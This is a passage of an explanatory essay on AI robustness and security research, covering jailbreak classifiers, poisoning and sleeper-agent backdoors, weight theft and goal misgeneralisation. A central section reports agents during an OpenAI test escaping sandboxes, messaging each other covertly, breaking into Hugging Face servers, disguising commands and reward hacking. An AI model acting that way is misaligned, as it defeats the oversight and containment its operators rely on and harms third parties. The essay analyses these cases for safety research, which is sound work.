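Developers now use a looser form of adversarial training on language models. They collect attacks that have succeeded and train the model to refuse them, or they disturb the numbers inside the model instead of the input text. Disturbances inside the model can again be given a size limit, although no user can type one. Rando and colleagues regard both approaches as ad hoc, and report that the original tests of some recent defences overstated how well they worked. A 2022 experiment cited by FAR.AI found that language models remained exploitable after a good deal of adversarial training. The early image papers therefore deserve some credit for contributing to safety, but the technique so far offers only partial protection.

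The habit of attacking other people's defences has carried over more fully. Researchers exposed the overstated results by designing new attacks for those defences, as Carlini and others had done with image classifiers. Readers can learn more about testing from one paper that breaks 10 defences than from the 10 papers that proposed them. This work is a small part of the literature but probably the most relevant, since a false belief that a filter or monitor works could be disastrous in either misuse or loss of control.

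The evidence on the defences themselves is mostly negative. The digit network that withstood every faint change failed when the background changed. Some researchers now hope to prevent a language model's harmful answers by detecting the pattern inside the model that precedes them. Rando and colleagues point out that similar detectors seemed to work for adversarial images until somebody designed attacks to evade them, and that newer attacks have already defeated some of the language-model detectors.

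Certificates have the weakest record because the guarantees in the table apply only to small changes in an image. They could still matter for a dangerous system that relies on cameras, if its attackers were somehow limited to faint changes. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues offer a guarantee that covers arbitrary text, whether from a user or from a system in training.

Supporters can reply that it's too early to judge. FAR.AI compares the field to cryptography, where people broke one cipher after another for decades before the modern standard, adopted in 2001, held up. It gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, 45% that they would do so afterwards and 35% that they never would. Its definition of solved was lenient, requiring only that nobody can exploit a system to cause catastrophe. But cryptographers could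 say exactly what a cipher had to withstand, as image researchers can within their chosen limit. People who defend language models can't do this yet. Unlike the critics of 2018, Rando and colleagues conclude that the field needs more small, well-defined problems, because if researchers can't make progress on those, they have little hope with the vaguer ones.

They also ask researchers to state whether a paper addresses a real vulnerability or is meant to advance understanding. Someone estimating the size of AI safety by its relevance to catastrophe could use this distinction to judge the papers on real vulnerabilities by the harm an attacker might do, and count the scientific ones only when somebody had used their results to protect a system capable of serious harm. On present evidence, that would exclude nearly all certificates and most defences for image classifiers, but keep some of the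 papers that showed how to test them.

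## Do jailbreak defences and model security bear on catastrophic risk?

Many people try to get forbidden answers out of chatbots, and some chatbots contain a lot of information about biology and hacking. Jailbreak research therefore has real attackers to study, whereas critics of research on adversarial examples struggled to find an attacker who needs to alter a photograph invisibly. Whether jailbreak defences reduce catastrophic risk depends on what else would have to happen before a forbidden answer led to a catastrophe.

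### From a question to a disaster

A better safeguard on a model saves lives only if the attacker could have managed every other step. For example, a man with no scientific training who wants to start an epidemic needs a model that knows enough to help him. He then has to defeat any safeguards its developer has added, get answers good enough to follow, and do the laboratory work before anyone stops him.

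There is fairly good evidence that models can help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 advanced systems. In one study, non-experts wrote step-by-step laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher for those who used an advanced model than for those who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet-only group had succeeded, about one in three of the model users would have. The institute has also confirmed in a laboratory that some instructions written by models can work. But the 4.7 figure covers only the writing, and a novice with good instructions would still have to carry them out.

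The evidence on hacking is more direct. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, without being asked to. This happened during a test in which OpenAI had switched off some of the agents' safeguards. A criminal who could get a model to do the same would have a powerful tool.

It's less clear how accurate a model's answers are after a jailbreak. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave one of Anthropic's models difficult science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly under normal conditions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32.3% under another. A novice who can't tell which answers are wrong might make no progress with such a model. But the UK AI Security Institute reports that its own jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as an unguarded model would give. The loss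 of accuracy evidently varies a lot between jailbreaks, and attackers will prefer those with the smallest loss.

The last step has the least evidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, mentions that people have already used models to help plan terrorist attacks and design explosive devices. That is serious, but it falls well short of mass death. The lack of a catastrophe so far could be because the danger is small or because capable models are too new.

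### A filter made from written rules

Developers usually train the main model to refuse dangerous requests, but Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, added separate models to check its inputs and outputs. They began with what they call a constitution, a plain-language list of the kinds of content that are permitted, such as explanations of school chemistry, and forbidden, such as help acquiring restricted chemicals.

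A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for each item on the list. Sharma and colleagues used programs to translate and rephrase them, and to disguise them with known jailbreak techniques. Another model generated new attacks. Sharma and colleagues trained two classifiers on the results, along with a large pool of harmless material to reduce false alarms. This method developed from adversarial training.

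The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier estimates, after each token (a word or part of a word) the main model writes, the chance that the full answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the answer stops. To cover a new danger, developers can edit the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a subject. They reasoned that a novice needs detailed and reliable help with many steps, so a jailbreak that happens to get one answer is much less dangerous. This is a sensible way to connect a security test to catastrophic risk, although an expert stuck on a single step might need only one answer.

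Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version of their defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. They spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got more than six answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's.

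That version also refused far too many harmless requests, so Sharma and colleagues built an improved one and tested it with automated attacks. The main model alone refused 14% of the jailbreak attempts, and with the classifiers it refused over 95%. On real traffic, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours refer to the early version, not to the one with the 0.38-point increase.

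### The 2026 version

Cunningham and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had people attack the earlier design further and found weaknesses. They replaced the pair of classifiers with one that reads each answer together with its question. The new classifier was harder to defeat but took 50% more compute to run.

Checking exchanges in two stages reduces the compute needed. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because each one only leads to a second check. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no compute. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then combines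 the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's.

The table shows how each design performed when people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, with those answers scoring at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Serious breaks | Attempts | Breaks per million attempts | Running cost (earlier design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
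|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design uses far less compute, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests. If it were as easy to break as the ordinary two-stage system, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious breaks on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the earlier design's higher rate, they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations treat each attempt as independent, but people refine one idea over many attempts, so luck could play an even larger part.

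Nobody in the bounty programme found an attack on either two-stage system that answered all eight questions at half an unguarded model's level of detail. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme, using automated tools and substantial effort, did find universal jailbreaks for the ordinary two-stage system. A more skilled attacker may therefore succeed even when a bounty programme finds no such attack.

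The size of the improvement in wrongful refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, a more than sevenfold drop. Compared with the 0.073% rate of their own version of the earlier design, the drop is about a third. Either way, the average user will rarely notice wrongful refusals. Biologists and chemists will probably notice them more, because the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

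### How long safeguards hold

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but the time this takes has increased. Its staff attacked two leading models, released six months apart, with requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack, and the institute expects a novice would have needed far longer.

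Safeguards for some other subjects and models have improved less. The institute found safeguards much easier to bypass on requests outside biology, and it defeated those of some very recent systems with basic, widely available jailbreaks. According to The Decoder, it later took six hours to develop a jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

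Seven hours of work is more likely to deter an impatient teenager than a state laboratory. So these safeguards probably do most against people without money or expertise, who would also gain most from a model's help. A state would gain less because it could more easily hire its own biologists.

FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand automated prompts against four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every subject cost $58 to find, and one for hacking alone cost $24. One for Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.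 It held some attacks back and assumed the attacker had little skill, so the real costs could be lower.

An attacker can choose the model that is easiest to break. Suppose one model has a 95% chance of withstanding a particular attacker and another has a 20% chance. If the two chances are independent and he tries both, he has an 81% chance of breaking at least one. Raising the stronger model to 99% lowers his chance only to about 80%, while raising the weaker one to 60% lowers it to 43%. This assumes either model could give him what he needs. If only the best-defended model can help with a particular weapon, improving its safeguards matters a great deal.

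FAR.AI adds that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack, and that other developers already run defences against each class. If so, much of the remaining danger from the weaker models comes from companies that haven't adopted existing methods. The UK institute reached a similar conclusion from different evidence: it found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences in resistance mostly to the effort companies put into defence. A rule requiring companies to use filters would do more to reduce this danger than another paper on filters.

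### Checking the user instead

A company could accept that determined people will fool its model and control who can try. Banks check customers' identities, watch for odd transactions and close accounts rather than relying on signatures being impossible to forge. An AI company can similarly reserve its most dangerous capabilities for known laboratories and security firms, monitor how people use them, and ban anyone who keeps asking about nerve agents. Anthropic has taken this approach with Claude Mythos, which The Decoder reported was available only to a small group while anyone could use GPT-5.5.

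One advantage of managed access is that it doesn't require anyone to solve a problem that image researchers have failed to solve for over a decade. It also makes long attacks riskier, since someone who spends seven hours probing a safeguard gives the company seven hours to notice him. And it lets a vetted vaccine researcher ask questions that a filter would block.

Companies that monitor and vet their users still need robustness research. A company with millions of users has to monitor them with software, and users can try to fool a monitoring model just as they can a filter. Vetting depends less on robust models, but it covers few people and can't stop a vetted person from misusing their access or losing a password.

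The more common answer is that these defences don't cover open-weight models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model on their own computers, where nobody checks identities or closes accounts. The UK institute reports that users can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals and disable any monitoring model that came with it. The developer also can't fix weaknesses in copies people have already downloaded. Citing outside estimates, the institute puts open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that a company restricts today may be freely available within a year.

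This answer is correct, but it applies equally to the classifiers described above. They also run on the company's computers, and anyone with the weights can leave them out. Open models are therefore a reason to study protections that stay inside the weights, but not a reason to prefer robust filters to managed access. The institute mentions early evidence that developers can keep a model from learning some harmful skills by removing the relevant material from its training data, but says it's unclear how precise or effective this is.

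Both methods can still give defenders more time. The institute describes a gap between when defenders know about a dangerous ability and when malicious people can cheaply use it. During those months, governments can prepare and developers can put the same ability to good use. Whether four to eight months is enough depends on the danger. A software company can patch a flaw in that time, but it would be very little time to prepare for a new disease.

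### Stolen weights and planted flaws

Someone who steals a closed model's weights can use it as if it were an open-weight model, so filters, user vetting and bans can't stop them. If a model could help with mass murder, protecting its weights therefore bears on catastrophic risk at least as directly as any jailbreak defence.

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of protection in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). At the first level, a developer can keep out amateurs. At the third, it should be able to stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and at the fifth, most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Much of this work is ordinary computer security, such as limiting who can copy a file, and would be much the same if the file held plans for an aircraft engine. Few of the people who do it publish papers on AI, so a count based on publications will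 miss most of them.

Attackers can plant a backdoor in a model by poisoning its training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of several sizes, up to 13 billion parameters, on data that included poisoned documents. About 250 of these were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Anyone who can put up a few hundred web pages could produce that many documents. People had assumed that an attacker would need to control some share of the training data, which becomes harder as the data grows. However, this backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the models were small by current standards.

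Removing a backdoor can be difficult. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training could teach the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, hiding the behaviour from testers. The researchers controlled the whole training process, so they showed that a dangerous backdoor can survive safety training, but not that an outsider could plant one.

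Research on detecting backdoors in language models could matter for both misuse and loss of control. An insider could plant a phrase that makes a model drop its refusals. People who worry about deceptive AI also fear a model that behaves well until it sees a particular trigger, whether a person planted the trigger or the model learned it in training. This research therefore has a much stronger claim to count as AI safety than its place in the security literature suggests. The claim is weaker for a paper on making a face recogniser ignore a piece of jewellery.

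### The attack on Hugging Face

In most of these cases the developer is trying to keep people out, but in July 2026 OpenAI failed to contain its own agents. The company gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws. The company ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and reduced the agents' safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

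The agents weren't supposed to communicate, but their sandboxes shared a service for installing software, and they found they could use it to leave each other messages. They also used flaws in the service to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four of its private code repositories. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

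METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI, estimates that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents had already worked out the answers to their tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, so the attack gained them nothing. The investigation had important limits. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and there was so much material that the investigators had to rely on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

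This is evidence for FAR.AI's argument about helper models. The earlier evidence for it came from gibberish and board games. Agents put enormous effort into fooling the system that judged them. OpenAI also found that during training, an agent had broken into where the test stored its reference answer, copied the answer and received a high reward, which would encourage it to do the same again. Such cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack.

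The agents also tried to deceive the scorer about their own actions. METR found that they disguised some commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw to alter these records changed what its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if the records accurately show the commands, but the commands did something other than what they appeared to do. This matters to anyone who plans to supervise agents by reading transcripts.

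### Is containment safety work?

A sceptic could call this an ordinary security failure. The agents got out through flaws in commercial software, which the supplier could fix without knowing anything about AI. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the evidence does not suggest that they were seeking power or freedom.

People who worry about loss of control have long argued that a system pursuing a dull goal could do great damage if breaking the rules helped it get there. Some of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised and then carried on. Others refused to take part, but hundreds went ahead. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Its technical report draws separate lessons for security and for alignment. The company's response includes stricter isolation, more monitoring and training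 that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken.

Work on containing and monitoring capable agents should therefore count even for someone who counts only research on catastrophic risk. ETO's broader definition already includes the monitoring and control of AI systems. This reasoning doesn't extend to the repair of the software service. That repair closed a security hole, but thousands of other repairs do so every year, and counting them all would classify a large part of the software industry as AI safety.

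Containment also involves limiting what an agent can learn from inside its sandbox. In an April 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute put an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. Without escaping, the agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the research.

OpenAI had tools that might have prevented the July attack, but neither was in place during the test. It says its current system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, and that agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. Both figures come from OpenAI's own checks after the attack, and it had improved its monitoring with hindsight, so a different incident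 might be harder to catch.

Better detection would not have been enough either. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security tool raised an alarm about the agents' activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the software service as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That may be one of its most useful changes, but a count of research papers would not include it.

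### Papers on models nobody needs to fear

Most of the evidence in this section comes from companies, a government institute and a nonprofit that tested leading models with their defences in place. Many academic studies of jailbreaks use small open models, or ones that developers have since replaced, and these often have no protection except their training to refuse. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the model without other defences refused only 14% of attacks, so a new attack that gets past refusal training alone is weak evidence about a system with several more layers of defence.

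It's hard to generalise from one model to another because the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much work went into it. A method that makes a weak model refuse more often may add nothing to a strong system, or may only block attacks that the system's filters already catch. The harm at stake also differs between models, since tricking a model into discussing nerve agents endangers nobody if it can't provide useful information about them.

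Academics still have good reasons for using such models. They can examine the models' internals, repeat an experiment a year later and publish every detail, whereas Sharma and colleagues withheld some details to protect their system. Some of the academics' results do reach the companies. The probe that lets Anthropic's filter run on so little compute relies on a technique that Cunningham and colleagues trace to a 2016 paper. Nobody counting AI safety papers in 2016 could have known that the technique would be used in a defence against chemical weapons.

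A count concerned with catastrophe should therefore include tests of deployed safeguards on models capable of serious harm, as well as work on protecting those models' weights and containing them when they act as agents. A jailbreak paper on a small model should count if it examines a weakness that the leading systems also have, or if a developer has adopted its method. Researchers could make this much easier to judge by repeating their main result on one current, fully defended system, but they often need the developer's permission.

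## Does reliability arrive with capability anyway?

AI companies spend heavily on making models more capable, and more capable models make many kinds of mistakes less often. If ordinary progress also makes models reliable in strange or hostile conditions, then a researcher who works on reliability adds little to safety, however important reliability is, because other people would have made the same improvement a little later while building a better product. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a checklist on which researchers indicate whether their work advances safety "along with, or as a consequence of" advancing other capabilities. Work that fits this description can still be useful, but a funder has less reason to pay for it from a safety budget.

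People concerned about AI safety have often assumed that adversarial robustness would improve as systems became more capable, according to FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. FAR.AI disagreed, but conceded that capability often helps. For example, image classifiers are harder to fool if they are first trained on a large, general dataset. How much capability helps seems to depend on the kind of reliability.

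### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input an anomaly score, which should be higher for inputs unlike the training data, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

The simplest score uses the classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw number z for each possible label, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

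p(label k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel's method uses only the largest of these probabilities, so the anomaly score can be 1 minus that probability. If the raw numbers for three labels are 4, 1 and 0, the largest probability is 0.94 and the anomaly score is 0.06. If they are 1, 0.5 and 0, the largest probability is 0.51 and the score is 0.49, so the second input is rated as more anomalous. The method can miss very strange inputs. For example, the random noise that a digit classifier labelled with 91% confidence would have an anomaly score of only 0.09.

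Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three familiar inputs score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and three unfamiliar ones score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The unfamiliar input at 0.3 scores higher than two of the familiar ones, and those at 0.5 and 0.9 score higher than all three. The unfamiliar input therefore scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector scores 1.

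A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a useful alarm, because somebody still has to choose the threshold. In this example, a threshold of 0.25 catches every unfamiliar input but also flags one familiar input in three, while a threshold of 0.45 gives no false alarms but misses one unfamiliar input in three. The choice is harder when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of those while flagging 5% of the familiar ones, only about one alarm in 56 is real, and the people who check the alarms may soon stop taking them seriously.

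### A capable agent with the wrong goal

People mainly link unfamiliar inputs to loss of control through goal misgeneralisation. An agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it in other situations, where the agent competently pursues the wrong goal.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. One used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end.

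*CoinRun* (2023) gives a formal definition of goal misgeneralisation. An agent's goal has misgeneralised if, in environments that differ from those it trained in, the agent earns little of the true reward but still acts capably and appears to be maximising some other reward. An agent that falls into every pit has also failed to generalise, but it isn't pursuing anything competently. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), goal misgeneralisation requires training environments that aren't diverse enough, or a substitute goal that correlates with the intended one during training but not afterwards.

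An agent that recognised the new situation could stop before doing damage. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) takes this approach in CoinRun, with agents that identify unfamiliar situations and hand control to an expert. This could be difficult when a goal has misgeneralised. A detector based on confidence works when an unfamiliar input makes the agent less confident, but an agent whose goal has misgeneralised still acts capably, by definition, and may stay confident. If it has learned to run to the end of the level, a coin in an odd place gives it no reason to be less confident about its next step. A detector that examined the whole image might pick up the misplaced coin, but it would also have to ignore the many harmless differences between levels.

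The 2021 experiments therefore show that the failure happens, but not that a good AUROC on photographs would help to catch it. They also used small agents in simple games, so they are weak evidence about how often large language models learn the wrong goal. In a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct and the agent still learns the wrong goal. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 are not a clear case, because OpenAI found that training had rewarded at least one similar break-in. The fault may have been in the reward itself.

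Greater capability doesn't obviously solve this problem, since a better player would reach the wrong end of the level faster. More varied training might solve it, because an agent that has seen coins in many places can't do well by ignoring them. Developers add variety for commercial reasons anyway, but they can only vary the features they think of.

### Measuring the overlap

It is easy to argue either side, so *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tried to measure the overlap between capability and safety by checking whether models that do better on general tests also do better on safety tests. The title refers to presenting an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

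They began with 26 open chat models and 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model i is:

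score_i = (B · PC₁)_i

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models' results. The best model scored 4.85 and the worst −7.56.

Finally, they used Spearman's rank correlation to compare the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −100% if one reverses the other. For n models, it equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for capability and 1, 2, 4, 3 for safety, the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the average correlation between two of their capability tests was 67.5%.

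The table gives their results for reliability. A positive number means that more capable models did better.

| Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard (ImageNet-A) | 97.9% |
| Language questions written to fool older models (ANLI) | 81.5% |
| Altered wording designed to fool older models (AdvGLUE) | 65.5% |
| A stronger version of the same (AdvGLUE++) | 45.8% |
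| Jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Jailbreaks written by another model (TAP) | −42.8% |
| Jailbreaks using a computed string of text (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Small computed changes to photographs (PGD) | −41.8% |
| Calibration by Brier score | 95.5% for language, 98.5% for images |
| Calibration by root-mean-square error | 20.1% for language, 15.2% for images |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Not measured |

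Whether adversarial robustness improves with capability therefore depends on the test. The tests that correlate highly with capability use a fixed set of questions or pictures, many of them chosen to fool models that are now obsolete. In AdvGLUE, the attacks made little difference. The unaltered versions of its questions had a correlation of 61.7%, so the altered ones measured much the same thing.

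The negative correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. With 26 models, a correlation between about −39% and 39% could easily be due to chance, and two of the three jailbreak results fall in that range. A weak model may also withstand a jailbreak because it can't write a useful answer to a dangerous question. The same tests gave correlations between −61.5% and −79.2% on base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. That would make sense if most base models tried to answer and only the more capable ones succeeded.

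Another problem with the PGD result is that all the classifiers compared had gone through adversarial training, some against barely altered pictures and others against much larger changes. Training against larger changes makes a classifier more robust but less accurate on ordinary pictures, which could produce a negative correlation by itself. The result is good evidence that robustness doesn't automatically improve with accuracy, but weaker evidence that progress in general makes classifiers easier to fool.

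Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration error and the Brier score are both used to measure it, but they give different results because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score into a calibration error and the average of p(1 − p), where p is the chance of being right at a given level of confidence. A model that is always 70% confident and right 70% of the time has a calibration error of zero, and so does one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time. But their Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.0475, and lower is better, so the more accurate model looks more than four times better on a measure that many people use for calibration.

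The root-mean-square error leaves accuracy out, so its low correlation is more informative, but the correlation varies between tests. It was 20.1% on a broad exam called MMLU and 47.9% on a test of physical common sense, where it exceeded Ren and colleagues' threshold for a low correlation. They also found that calibration error was 11.5% higher on average in chat models than in base models, so a step that developers take to make models more useful seems to make their confidence less trustworthy.

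Ren and colleagues give no value for out-of-distribution detection because they left out anomaly detection, along with several other areas that lacked well-established benchmarks. The calibration figures can't substitute for one, because AUROC depends only on whether unfamiliar inputs score higher than familiar ones, and a model whose confidence is always too high could still have a perfect AUROC. Ren and colleagues mention that researchers in this area often compare detectors on the same underlying model, which prevents anyone from winning with a more capable model, but they warn that people tend to abandon such customs once a benchmark becomes popular.

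The study tested models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have added many more safeguards to later ones. But the UK AI Security Institute's more recent tests, described earlier, support the same conclusion about jailbreaks.

### A superhuman player with a blind spot

If capability were enough to make a system robust, we would expect to see it in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human, the rules allow few kinds of attack, and the programs train entirely against opponents that play to win.

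The attack described earlier nevertheless beat KataGo in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The attacking program could send positions to KataGo's network and see its responses, but it couldn't see the network's internal settings. It learned by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions, then stronger ones that searched further ahead. It learned only from its own moves, so training didn't push it to imitate KataGo's style.

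Human amateurs can beat the attacking program, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before it loses the stones. An alarm based on that estimate would have gone off too late. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program.

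Extra search helped KataGo resist the attack, but the attacker still won most games even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. The improved KataGo never lost to the original attacker. But a new attacker, which had trained with 6% as much computing power as KataGo, beat the December 2023 version in 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. It used a different trick that led KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. Another attacker used a larger ring to beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

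Tseng and colleagues then trained attacker and defender against each other for nine rounds. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions. A separate attacker, with less than 5% of the defender's training, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made some attacks much harder. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a different design, a vision transformer. It lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker, so the old design probably did not cause the weakness.

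They found that any fixed attack was easy to defend against. The defences failed because the attacker could adapt, and most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring, which a person can easily learn to avoid. This fits the results of Ren and colleagues, in which more capable models did better on old collections of tricks but not on jailbreaks.

Go may still be a special case. KataGo trained by playing itself, so it may never have faced an opponent that built such rings, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this kind of training contributed to the weakness. FAR.AI also notes that KataGo struggles with positions that need careful counting. Perhaps KataGo lacks the relevant kind of capability, and a system with a more general understanding of the game would notice the ring. But this explanation makes it hard to test the claim that reliability arrives with capability, because any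 system with a blind spot would count as not yet capable enough.

### Bigger models and longer thinking

Researchers have also tested whether language models, which are more general than Go programs, become more robust as they grow. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) covers several model families, attacks and classification tasks, such as recognising spam. It compares how much computing power a defender uses for adversarial training with how much an attacker needs to overcome it. The attacker had the advantage at every model size studied, because when the defender used more computing power, the amount the attacker needed rose by a smaller factor. For example, the defender might have to use 100 times as much to make the attacker use 10 times as much.

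The study also found that adversarial training of larger models might eventually give the defender the advantage if the trends continued. Developers would still have to do the training, so this supports the view that capability makes robustness research more productive rather than unnecessary.

The best evidence that reliability improves automatically with capability comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, without any adversarial training for the tasks studied, though there were important exceptions. If this held generally, companies would get much of their robustness as a by-product of making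 models better at mathematics.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) later showed that longer reasoning could make smaller open models more robust too, but only if attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When they could, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This might happen because each step is another chance to reveal something the attacker wants. If that chance is 1% per step, ten steps reveal it about 10% of the time and a hundred steps about 63% of the time. Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses outside tools while it reasons gives them other ways to attack.

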